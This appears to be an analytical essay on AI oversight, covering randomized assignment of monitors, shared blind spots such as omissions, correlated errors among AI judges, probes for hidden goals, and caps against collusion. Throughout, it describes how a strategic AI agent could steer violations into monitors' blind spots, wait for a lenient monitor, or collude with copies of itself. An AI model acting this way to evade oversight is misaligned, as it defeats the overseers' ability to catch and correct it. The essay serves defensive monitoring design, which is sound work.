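Machine-learning researchers have studied a closely related problem with classifiers, which sort inputs into classes as a monitor sorts outputs into "flag" and "pass". An adversary can alter each input within some limit, and the adversarial risk is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong when the adversary picks the best alteration. The researchers ask whether choosing a classifier at random for each input gives a lower risk than using the best single one.

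*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) considers a defender with two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs. In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker always gets past the classifier it aims at, and the other with probability 1 − Δ. The defender should choose between the classifiers with a fair coin toss, even if one is much more accurate, and the attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Against indiscriminate attacks, which aren't tailored to particular inputs, the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier. This matches the example above, where always using A was better against an AI that didn't adapt.

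The coin doesn't help much in the targeted case if both classifiers are good. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. But the 95% figure assumes the classifiers disagree about attacks no more often than about ordinary inputs. A and B could agree on nearly every harmless change and still disagree about most violations, so an overseer should measure disagreement on violations specifically.

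Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition for two classifiers. Let η<sub>A</sub> and η<sub>B</sub> be their adversarial risks, and let *r* be the share of inputs on which the adversary could fool either one, but not both with the same alteration. A random draw beats the better classifier if and only if

*r* > |η<sub>A</sub> − η<sub>B</sub>|.

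The best draw is then always a fair coin, with a risk of (η<sub>A</sub> + η<sub>B</sub> − *r*)/2.

In the monitor example, the best probability of drawing A was 5/12 rather than a half because the AI there knows less. It knows how often each monitor catches each kind of violation, whereas this adversary knows exactly which alterations will fool which classifier. Suppose instead that the AI could prepare one violation of each kind for every task and knew for certain which monitors would pass them. If the four verdicts are independent, the AI gets past A with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 and past B with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, and *r* is about 0.40. The condition holds easily. A fair coin catches 41% of violations, compared with 18% for A alone and 24% for B alone. Drawing at random still helps a lot against such a well-informed AI, though it catches fewer violations than the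 55% in the matrix game.

For larger pools, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a random draw is never worse than the worst classifier in the pool. They also prove that the draw's risk is at least the smallest of η<sub>1</sub>, η<sub>2</sub>/2, η<sub>3</sub>/3 and so on, where η<sub>1</sub> is the lowest risk of any single classifier, η<sub>2</sub> the second lowest and η<sub>3</sub> the third. For example, if an adversary can fool each of four classifiers 80% of the time, a draw from them has a risk of at least 20%, and it can get that low only if no alteration fools two classifiers at once. In practice, alterations that fool one classifier often fool others too.

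Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. If the adversary is penalized even slightly for altering inputs, there is no equilibrium in which both sides act deterministically, and for any deterministic classifier some random mixture does better in the worst case. They also built a practical defence that used one classifier 90% of the time and another 10%. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that two research groups later broke it. The 90:10 split also looks suspicious given Dbouk and Shanbhag's own theorem, which implies that an uneven split between two classifiers is never the only optimal one.

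*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) extends von Neumann's result to this setting, where each side may have infinitely many options. If both sides can randomize, the game has a value, and the defender can get arbitrarily close to that value. In the paper's simplest example, an adversary can make either of two classifiers wrong on every input, but choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the error rate to three quarters.

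*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for deciding whether a particular pool is worth mixing, which these existence results don't provide. The risk of a random draw is the average risk of its members minus the average "matching penny gap" over inputs. For each input, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that some alteration could fool, minus the highest probability with which any one alteration fools the classifier drawn. A draw beats the best single classifier exactly when the average gap is larger than the amount by which its members' average risk exceeds the best one's. For the well-informed AI, a fair coin between A and B has an average gap of 0.20, while their average risk is only 0.03 higher than the best single monitor's.

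If the gap is zero, the draw can't beat the best single classifier. This happens with one monitor that has several possible thresholds, because an output that passes at the strictest threshold passes at all of them. A random threshold can still be useful if the adversary has to give something up to stay below the strictest one. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) studied this for a network intrusion detector, counting losses from both false alarms and missed attacks. Randomizing over thresholds forced a rational attacker to design less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the detector's expected loss. This suggests that random thresholds are most useful to an overseer for violations that come in degrees, such as how much of a task the AI skips.

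Related work studies people who adapt to a known decision rule, such as loan applicants who adjust what they report to a bank. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best random rule is never worse than the best fixed rule, because a random rule can put all its probability on one fixed rule. It also shows that the best random rule is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good rules for which no single response is best against both. The proof assumes that the applicant's best response is the worst one for the bank. This seems doubtful for loans, since a creditworthy applicant may also polish an application, but it fits monitoring fairly well.

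### When a fixed combination does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use their formula to compare a random draw with single classifiers from the same pool. They also compare it with fixed rules that combine several classifiers. With two classes, every random draw has a corresponding fixed rule with an adversarial risk at least as low. This rule runs every classifier, adds up the weights of those that flag the input, and flags the input if the total exceeds a fixed threshold.

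A weighted vote with a well-chosen fixed threshold does at least as well as a random draw, because the draw is equivalent to the same vote with a random threshold. If the monitors that would flag an output have a total weight of 0.7, a random draw flags it with probability 0.7, and so does a vote whose threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The draw's risk is therefore the average of the vote's risk over all thresholds, and at least one threshold has a risk no higher than that average.

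With a fair coin between A and B, there are only two such votes. One flags a change if either monitor flags it, and the other flags it only if both do. The well-informed AI is caught 78% of the time under the first rule and 4% under the second, which average to the coin's 41%. The rules' false-positive rates, 9.75% and 0.25%, average to the coin's 5%. However much weight the company gives to false alarms, one of the two rules is at least as good as the coin.

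But a vote requires running both monitors on every change, and the theorem doesn't account for the extra run. With an average of one run per change, the company could use the first rule on only half of its changes and would catch 39%, slightly less than with the coin.

The theorem also assumes that the AI knows exactly what each monitor will pass. If the AI knows only the detection rates, the draw can be the best option even when running both monitors costs nothing. If 40 of the 4,000 daily changes contain violations, the 5/12 draw guarantees 22 catches with 198 false alarms. Flagging a change when either monitor flags it guarantees about 34 catches with 386 false alarms, and requiring both to agree guarantees 6 catches with 10 false alarms. The draw is the best of the three if the company considers one catch worth between 13 and 16 false alarms. This range is narrow, so a company that can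 afford both monitors will usually do better with a fixed rule.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a similar way to remove randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs. It also replaces one run with many, taking a majority vote over copies of the classifier whose noise is drawn in advance. The vote performs about as well as the original classifier, and the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of alterations the adversary can make.

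With three or more classes, a random classifier can beat every deterministic one, including those that combine the whole pool. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five inputs in a ring, each belonging to its own class. The adversary can alter any two neighbours so that they look identical. A deterministic classifier has to give the ambiguous input one label, so it can protect at most one of each pair of neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five inputs, for a risk of at least 3/5. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is right half the time on every input, for a risk of 1/2. In other examples, randomizing lowers the risk by close to 1/2.

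A monitor that only flags or passes outputs has two classes, so this advantage doesn't apply to it. The advantage could matter for a monitor that routes each change to the security team, to the test engineers or straight into the product, for example.

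## What shared blind spots take away

Choosing randomly between monitors A and B works because each catches the kind of violation the other tends to miss. Suppose the software company's AI can also commit violation 3, such as leaving out a safeguard the task called for, and neither monitor is good at noticing omissions.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Violation 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
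| Violation 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If the company draws A with probability *x*, it catches violation 3 at a rate of 0.10 + 0.05*x*. This rate is highest when *x* = 1, so the company should always use A. Even then, its guaranteed detection rate falls from 0.55 to 0.15. If it kept drawing A with probability 5/12, the guaranteed rate would be 0.12.

A kind of violation that every monitor in the pool tends to miss is a shared blind spot, and it limits every possible draw. The rate at which a draw catches violation *i* is an average of the monitors' rates, weighted by the probabilities *x*<sub>j</sub>. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so

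Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub>*d*<sub>ij</sub> ≤ max<sub>j</sub> *d*<sub>ij</sub>.

The guaranteed detection rate *v* is at most the draw's rate on any one violation. It is therefore at most the smallest of these maxima:

*v* ≤ min<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> *d*<sub>ij</sub>.

No draw can guarantee a higher detection rate than the best monitor achieves on the violation that the whole pool handles worst. If this ceiling is low, no draw can give a good guarantee. A high ceiling isn't enough, though, because with only violations 1 and 2 it was 0.8 and the best draw guaranteed 0.55.

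Deterrence also requires many more checks. With the AI's gain of 1 and loss of 9 unchanged, the company now has to check 67% of changes, up from 18%, to make the AI indifferent between violating and complying. Running both monitors on a change can raise detection above the ceiling, but it doubles the number of monitor runs per checked change, and the union bound still limits the detection rate for violation 3 to 0.25.

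An overseer can tolerate some blind spots if it has reason to think the AI would gain little from the violations in them. For example, if violation 3 were worth only 0.2 to the AI, the old 5/12 draw would still deter it at a checking rate of 18%, the same rate that deters the other two violations.

### How alike AI monitors are

Monitors would rarely share blind spots if their errors were independent. Several groups have measured how far from independent the errors of AI judges, which are models that grade or compare texts, are in practice.

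Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To express this as a number of independent judges, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics. The average of *k* independent verdicts has 1/*k* of the variance of a single verdict, and an average correlation of *r* multiplies that variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The effective number of judges is therefore

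*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 here. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

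Varying the monitors' models or instructions, the obvious response, can still leave shared blind spots. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompts each and had them choose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On the main dataset, judges that shared a prompt style or model family were no more alike in their errors than judges that didn't. On a second dataset, judges from the same family did make more similar errors, but the ten were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

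More accurate judges made more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. These judges were right on 92% of the pairs on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how much each model's answers agreed with those of other developers' models in its group, beyond the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The tests were all multiple-choice, and a correlation across existing models doesn't show that capability itself causes the similarity.

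### Why correlation is indirect evidence

None of these three studies tested random assignment. Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are, without pooling their verdicts. Kohli studied pooled verdicts, as did Hossain and colleagues. Correlated errors make pooling less effective because the second monitor tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. Random assignment uses only one verdict per output. Its guaranteed detection rate depends on how often each monitor catches each kind of violation, not on whether A and B miss the same individual examples within a kind.

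The judges also worked on ordinary test items that nobody had designed to evade them. The average correlation over such items can be low even when a strategic AI has a safe option. Suppose the company tests A and B on equal numbers of violations 1, 2 and 3, and their errors are independent within each kind. The correlation between their misses is then −0.08, and the formula gives 2.2 effective monitors. By this measure the pair is slightly better than two independent monitors, even though drawing between them at random is useless against an AI that can choose violation 3.

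With three or more monitors, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three monitors each miss half of all violations and every pair errs independently, all three might miss the same violation a quarter of the time, or never. The rate is a quarter when each violation is missed by either exactly one monitor or all three, and zero when each is missed by either exactly two or none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and argues for measuring the all-wrong rate directly. No vote or rule for choosing among models' answers can be right more often than one minus that rate.

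Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The task format also mattered. On one set of science questions, the models almost never all failed when they could pick from a list of answers, but all of them failed on 10 of the same 79 questions when they had to write their own. A monitor's verdict has only two options, but finding the fault that justifies a flag is more like writing an answer, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often monitors fail together.

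If all the monitors are wrong on the same 5% of items, this reduces detection only slightly when violations are spread across items as they are in the test. But if an AI can steer its violations toward that 5%, the highest possible detection rate falls close to zero.

### What AI reviewers miss together

The closest to a direct measurement of shared blind spots comes from studies of AI peer review. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so all of them missed the other seven. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) also injected errors into papers. The best model caught 71.6% of them, and the models together caught 83.3%.

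These totals show that the systems have different weak spots, but they come from running every system on every paper. Choosing one of the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard at random would catch 54 errors on average, fewer than always using the best one. The systems also all missed the same seven errors, so the guaranteed detection rate against someone who could choose which error to commit would be zero, whatever the odds of choosing each system.

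All seven errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. The sample is small, and Litvak spot-checked the 100 errors rather than verifying each by hand. Still, the pattern is plausible in code too, because a missing permission check leaves no suspicious line to notice.

Monitors of coding agents also share weak spots. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored the severity of failures that researchers had inserted into 2,904 agent runs. Most of the models did worst on failures to follow instructions, and nearly all did comparatively well on unwanted deletions. The strongest models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, did well on all five kinds of failure, so a weaker partner has less to add. Scoring errors correlated at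 up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models, and the best combinations always mixed model families. But the best three models together reached a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference scores, only slightly above the 0.90 for Opus 4.8 alone. Apollo Research also chose the combinations using the same data it scored them on.

Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, is more sceptical about crossing families. The study compared 24 open-weight models as monitors of code that sometimes contained deliberate backdoors. Combinations of monitors with different origins caught no more backdoors than combinations of equally skilled monitors with the same origin. When Jha selected combinations on one set of backdoors and tested them on another, the best single monitor beat them all. Skilled monitors agreed more, largely because they found the same real backdoors,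 while weak ones disagreed because they made different mistakes.

This weakens the case for mixing frontier and open-weight monitors. Hossain and colleagues found that pairs of one frontier and one open-weight judge had an error correlation of only 0.07, so mixing the two groups greatly increased the effective number of judges. But a weak monitor should sometimes be drawn only if it catches some kind of violation more often than the strong ones do, and low correlation doesn't establish that. Jha tested a single type of sabotage with fairly small models, and both studies combined scores from several models, whereas a random draw would use only one. These results give reason to doubt that a second developer's model will automatically fill a gap, though it may still fill one.

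### Choosing a varied pool

Given this bound, a simple way to choose a new monitor is to find the violation with the lowest ceiling and look for a monitor that catches it more often. For example, the company could add a monitor C that catches 60% of violation 3 but only 10% of violations 1 and 2. C's average catch rate is low, but drawing A, B and C with probabilities of about 22%, 31% and 46% would catch each kind of violation 34% of the time, more than double the previous guarantee. A monitor that caught 95% of violations 1 and 2 but only 12% of violation 3 would have a much higher average but leave the guarantee at 15%.

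A monitor like C probably needs information that the others lack, such as the agent's reasoning text if they read only its actions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that access to the reasoning improved detection when an agent revealed a hidden task there but left no evidence of it in its actions. An added monitor should fill gaps like this one, as long as the reasoning can be trusted.

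Monitors that see different evidence don't always have different strengths. *Don't Build the Router Yet* (Amanfu, 2026) compared a monitor of actions with a monitor of reasoning on 130 agent runs. The reasoning monitor did better on all 42 subtle attacks and on 20 of the 28 obvious ones, and tied on the other eight. Giving the action monitor any weight made detection worse. The test was small, and it was unusually easy for the reasoning monitor because the agents wrote out the attack instructions. If agents stopped doing that, the action monitor might become the better one, so there is a case for keeping it in the pool even though, based on these runs alone, it should never be drawn.

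Probes, which read a model's internal activations, can catch things that no reader of the text could. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to recognise when a model states something it believes to be false. In one test, they questioned models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so a monitor that reads only the text must flag both equally often, and its detection rate for the lie is no higher than its false-positive rate. For one of the models with a hidden goal, a probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%.

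The probe also had a blind spot on the same model. The model's developers had trained it to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers only. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in that role, may not believe it has the goal. Probes trained this way also aren't meant to catch statements that are true but misleading. The best probes caught more sabotage by agents than text monitors that read only actions did. On one model, the gap was 25 to 28 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1%. This comparison shows which monitor is better overall, but to randomize between them, an overseer would also need to know which kinds of sabotage the text monitor catches more often than the probe.

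People and AI monitors differ in what they look for and how often they find it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that developers write for AI agents. Concerns about something missing made up 24.6% of human reviewers' comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers' comments, while AI reviewers wrote far more about formatting. When three AI reviewers were given the same changes and the full code repositories, together they raised only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed. Many of these concerns were judgements about whether a rule should exist, which are harder to settle than whether code contains a backdoor. Even so, the figures support including people in a pool whose AI monitors overlook omissions.

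On other tasks, people may add nothing. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another and largely uncorrelated with people's. But the models caught an average of only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator, and people did no better than chance on those images. Random guesses are uncorrelated with the models' errors, so the low correlation between people and models didn't prevent a shared blind spot.

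An overseer should therefore test each candidate monitor on the pool's worst violation, at the same false-positive rate as the existing monitors, before paying for it. Cost can then limit how much of the benefit the overseer gets. If C were a team of people, for example, a 46% share of the draws would require them to read about 1,850 code changes a day.

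## Assigning monitors under limits of skill, supply and trust

Suppose monitor C is a team of people who can read only 400 of the 4,000 daily changes. Its share of the draws is then at most 10%, far below its 46% in the best draw without this limit. If the overseer adds the limit to the linear programme, the best draw gives A about 89%, B about 1% and the team 10%, and the guarantee falls from 34% to 19%.

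Monitors may also be better at checking some outputs than others, and some may be biased towards the AI they check. Academic conferences face all of these problems when they assign papers to reviewers, and their methods apply fairly directly to assigning monitors.

### Capped random assignment in peer review

Reviewers at a large computer science conference bid on the papers they would like to review. Software combines the bids with a measure of how closely each paper matches each reviewer's own publications to give every reviewer-paper pair a similarity score. The standard method then picks the assignment with the highest total similarity that keeps everyone's workload within limits. Because this method is predictable, a reviewer who wants to help a friend or hurt a rival can often get that person's paper by bidding for it and against all the others.

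*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a random assignment instead. The organisers first set a cap *Q*<sub>rp</sub> on the probability that reviewer *r* gets paper *p*. They can use the same cap for every pair or a lower one for risky pairs, such as a reviewer and a paper by a former co-author.

A linear programme then chooses the actual probabilities *F*<sub>rp</sub>. If *S*<sub>rp</sub> is the similarity score, the programme maximizes the expected total

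Σ<sub>r</sub> Σ<sub>p</sub> *S*<sub>rp</sub>*F*<sub>rp</sub>

subject to

0 ≤ *F*<sub>rp</sub> ≤ *Q*<sub>rp</sub>, Σ<sub>r</sub> *F*<sub>rp</sub> = ℓ for every paper, and Σ<sub>p</sub> *F*<sub>rp</sub> ≤ *k* for every reviewer.

Each paper gets ℓ reviewers, and no reviewer gets more than *k* papers. When an overseer assigns monitors, the papers are outputs, the reviewers are monitors, and *k* is the maximum number of outputs a monitor can handle.

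The last step is to draw an assignment with these probabilities. All the outputs must be assigned together, because separate draws could overload a monitor. Suppose there are two outputs and two monitors, and each monitor can check only one output. The first monitor should get output 1 with probability 0.7 and output 2 with probability 0.3, with these probabilities reversed for the second monitor. If each output's monitor were drawn separately, both outputs would go to the same monitor 42% of the time.

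Jecmen and colleagues avoid this by shifting probability around a loop. Raising the first monitor's probability for output 1 by 0.3 means lowering its probability for output 2 by 0.3 and doing the opposite for the second monitor. The totals for each monitor and each output stay the same, and all four probabilities are now 0 or 1. Shifting by 0.7 in the other direction also makes every probability 0 or 1, but with the outputs swapped. The algorithm picks the first shift with probability 0.7, so each monitor gets each output exactly as often as intended. In a larger problem, it repeats such shifts until no fractions remain.

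### A small example with three monitors

Suppose each output needs one monitor and the pool has three, with qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Quality here is the detection rate for the only kind of violation that matters. The table also gives the detection rate if the best monitor favours the AI and never flags it.

| Cap on each monitor | Shares of the 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 monitors | Detection rate | Detection rate if the 0.9 monitor favours the AI |
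| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.90 | 0 |
| One half | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| One third | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.73 | 0.43 |

A cap below one third is impossible, since three monitors couldn't then cover every output.

Unlike A or B, the 0.9 monitor is the best in its pool at everything, so if all three are honest, a cap can only do harm. The cap limits the damage from trusting the wrong monitor.

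A cap of one half loses 5 percentage points if the best monitor is honest and gains 40 if it favours the AI, so the cap helps on average when the chance of favouritism is above 11%. Tightening the cap to one third loses another 12 points in the first case and gains only 3 more in the second, because it brings in a much weaker monitor. That would be worthwhile only if the best monitor were more than 78% likely to favour the AI, and an overseer who believed that should remove that monitor from the pool.

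How much a cap weakens monitoring therefore depends mostly on how good the next-best monitors are. An overseer can calculate this for several caps before choosing one.

### What the cap costs at real conferences

Jecmen and colleagues tested their method on similarity scores reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at one half kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. The researchers also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bids for one target paper and against all the others. Under the standard method, the reviewer with the eighth-closest match to a paper would never get it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it by bidding dishonestly. Even the hundredth-closest could get it more than 25% of the time this way. The cap limited the chance of success to at most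 50% in every case.

A 9% loss of similarity need not mean 9% worse reviews, because similarity is only a prediction of how good a review will be. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) looked at the reviews themselves, from a workshop with 95 papers and from the AAAI 2022 conference, which had 8,450. It found that randomization reduced their quality only marginally. (The same randomness made it possible to estimate how other assignment rules would have done, which is useful for comparing monitors too.)

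Several AAAI conferences have used the method, and OpenReview, a widely used conference system, includes it. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022) compares it with six alternatives. The method's main strength is that the cap holds whatever the dishonest reviewer knows or can falsify. Some other defences work only if the text-matching scores are genuine, or only against colluders from the same region. The method's main weakness is that a dishonest reviewer can easily work out the best strategy and may well reach the cap. An overseer should therefore treat a cap of one half as a likely success rate for favouritism, rather than a remote worst case.

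A single cap can also leave some randomness unused. If three monitors are equally good and the cap is one half, giving half the outputs to each of two monitors scores the same in the linear programme as giving a third to each of the three, and standard solvers tend to return the first answer. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by replacing each probability *x* in the objective with a function such as *x* − β*x*². Each increase in one monitor's share then adds less to the objective than the one before, so the solver spreads the work among monitors of similar quality.

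On bidding data from one conference, this change made assignments more random by four other measures without raising the highest probability. On the ICLR data, the highest probability rose by 0.02. For a pool with several nearly equal monitors, the change seems to have little downside.

### Why caps limit collusion

A cap of *q* means that at least a fraction 1 − *q* of violations go to a monitor other than the one that favours the AI. This follows arithmetically, whatever the reason for that monitor's leniency. But the AI must not be able to find out which monitor it has drawn, or it could wait for the lenient one before committing a violation.

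The cap limits how often favouritism works but can't prevent it. A dishonest reviewer usually wants to be assigned one particular paper, while an AI that produces 4,000 changes a day can try repeatedly. With a cap of one half, two attempts have a 75% chance of reaching the lenient monitor at least once. But each attempt also has a 40% chance of getting caught by the 0.8 monitor. If the AI's gain and loss stay at 1 and 9, checking slightly more than 25% of changes would still deter it, compared with about 12% without the favouritism.

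Among people, random assignment may also make collusion harder to organise. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) studies reviewers who meet on public platforms and agree to bid on each other's papers and give inflated scores. A reviewer assigned to a partner's paper gains nothing from writing the dishonest review, because the partner decides separately whether to return the favour. Such deals therefore last only if each side can notice and punish a partner who doesn't deliver.

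In their simulated conference of 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, a capped random assignment reduced the success rate of the most effective collusion from 67% to 31% while keeping 96.8% of the match quality for honest reviewers. A rule that only prevents two reviewers from getting each other's papers reduced the rate only to 66.5%.

The lower success rate also makes it hard to tell whether a partner is cheating, because one who fails to get the paper may have bid and been unlucky, or may never have bid. At a success rate of 67%, three failures in a row happen by bad luck less than 4% of the time, so they are good grounds for suspicion. At 31%, they happen about a third of the time. Xing and Brian calculate that at 31%, colluders would have to wait for more than six failures before leaving, to avoid dropping reliable partners too often, but the threat of leaving deters cheats only if it takes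 effect within about five. Those thresholds depend on guesses about what a publication is worth and how long partnerships last, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the exact numbers.

### Monitors built from the AI they check

An AI and its monitor may be two copies of the same model with different instructions. The arithmetic of the cap still applies unchanged, but the second benefit, making partners hard to judge, probably doesn't. Two copies might go easy on each other without any deal because they find the same excuses convincing, and then neither has to check that the other is keeping its side of a deal.

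The overseer would find it hard to tell such leniency from a conspiracy. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that shared training data and similar designs can make AI systems look coordinated when they aren't. With a cap, the overseer doesn't have to settle this first, because a missed violation does the same harm either way. Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating the overseeing AI systems and using models from different developers. Their paper surveys ideas from human institutions and doesn't test how well either suggestion works for monitors.

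A cap on each monitor does little if several monitors run on the same model. Suppose the 0.9 and 0.8 monitors are both copies of the AI they check. With a cap of one half each, they would split all the outputs between them, and a violation that both copies excuse would always pass. The overseer should cap the combined share of the two copies at one half. The best draw then splits the outputs between the 0.9 and 0.5 monitors, for a detection rate of 0.70 if all the monitors are honest and 0.25 if the copies aren't. This cap lowers detection substantially because the only monitor that isn't a copy is weak, which is a good argument for paying to find a better one.

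A related rule helps when several monitors check each output. Jecmen and colleagues give a way to prevent two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, from getting the same paper. On the ICLR data, with random groups of 15, this lowered similarity no further than the cap of one half already had. With only three very large groups, it lowered similarity by 0.9%. An overseer who runs two monitors on sensitive changes could use this rule to ensure they come from different developers.

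### Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat

Some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must have a private auditor measure their pollution three times a year. Normally, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who therefore has a reason to please the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment that randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new auditing rules and left the rest under the old ones.

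Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, while plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

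Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants as above the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements put 59% above it. Most of the reported figures were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules reduced this false reporting by about 80%. They also reduced the plants' actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Part of that reduction reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

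The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package. They also argue that the rules depend on each other. Repeat measurements alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Random assignment alone wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements, as the old fees often didn't.

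Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so the pay probably caused that part of the improvement. But auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution in the first year. This can't be credited to random assignment alone, because the new rules also included a flat fee and repeat measurements. Better auditors don't seem to be the explanation, because the same audit firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

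Surprise can't explain the result, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. Random assignment took away the plants' power to choose and dismiss their auditors, but a regulator could have done the same with a fixed list. The closest lesson for AI is probably about who picks the monitor. A product team that wants its agent in use quickly shouldn't choose the monitor, pay for it or set its threshold, whether or not the assignment is random. The repeat measurements are also easy to copy by having a second monitor recheck a random 20% of the first one's verdicts.

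### Randomized patrols at Los Angeles airport

Airport police have a similar shortage of monitors, but the places they guard differ in importance. Police at Los Angeles International Airport can't staff every road checkpoint or send dog teams to every terminal at once, and an attacker can watch their routine for weeks. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program developed at the University of Southern California, to decide when to set up checkpoints and where to send the dogs.

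ARMOR models this as a game with commitment, in which the attacker observes the pattern and picks the target that looks best. The police enter estimates of how much each target matters to both sides. ARMOR calculates the best probabilities, allowing for several possible types of attacker, and draws a schedule from them. Officers can add requirements or override it.

A simple version has one dog team and two terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 at the first terminal and 1 at the second, and an attack gains nothing if the team is at that terminal. If the team covers the first terminal with probability *c* and the second the rest of the time, an attack on the first is worth 3(1 − *c*) on average and an attack on the second is worth *c*. The two are equal at *c* = 3/4, where the attacker expects 0.75 from either. If the team always guarded the first terminal, the attacker could gain 1 for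 certain by attacking the second.

The software company could divide its senior engineers between payment code and internal tools in the same way. The riskier code should get most of their attention, but not all of it. ARMOR's record is less useful for judging how well this works, because attacks on airports are too rare to show whether the patrols prevented any. The Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard later adopted similar systems, which at least suggests that organisations can work with random schedules.

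### Learning the probabilities

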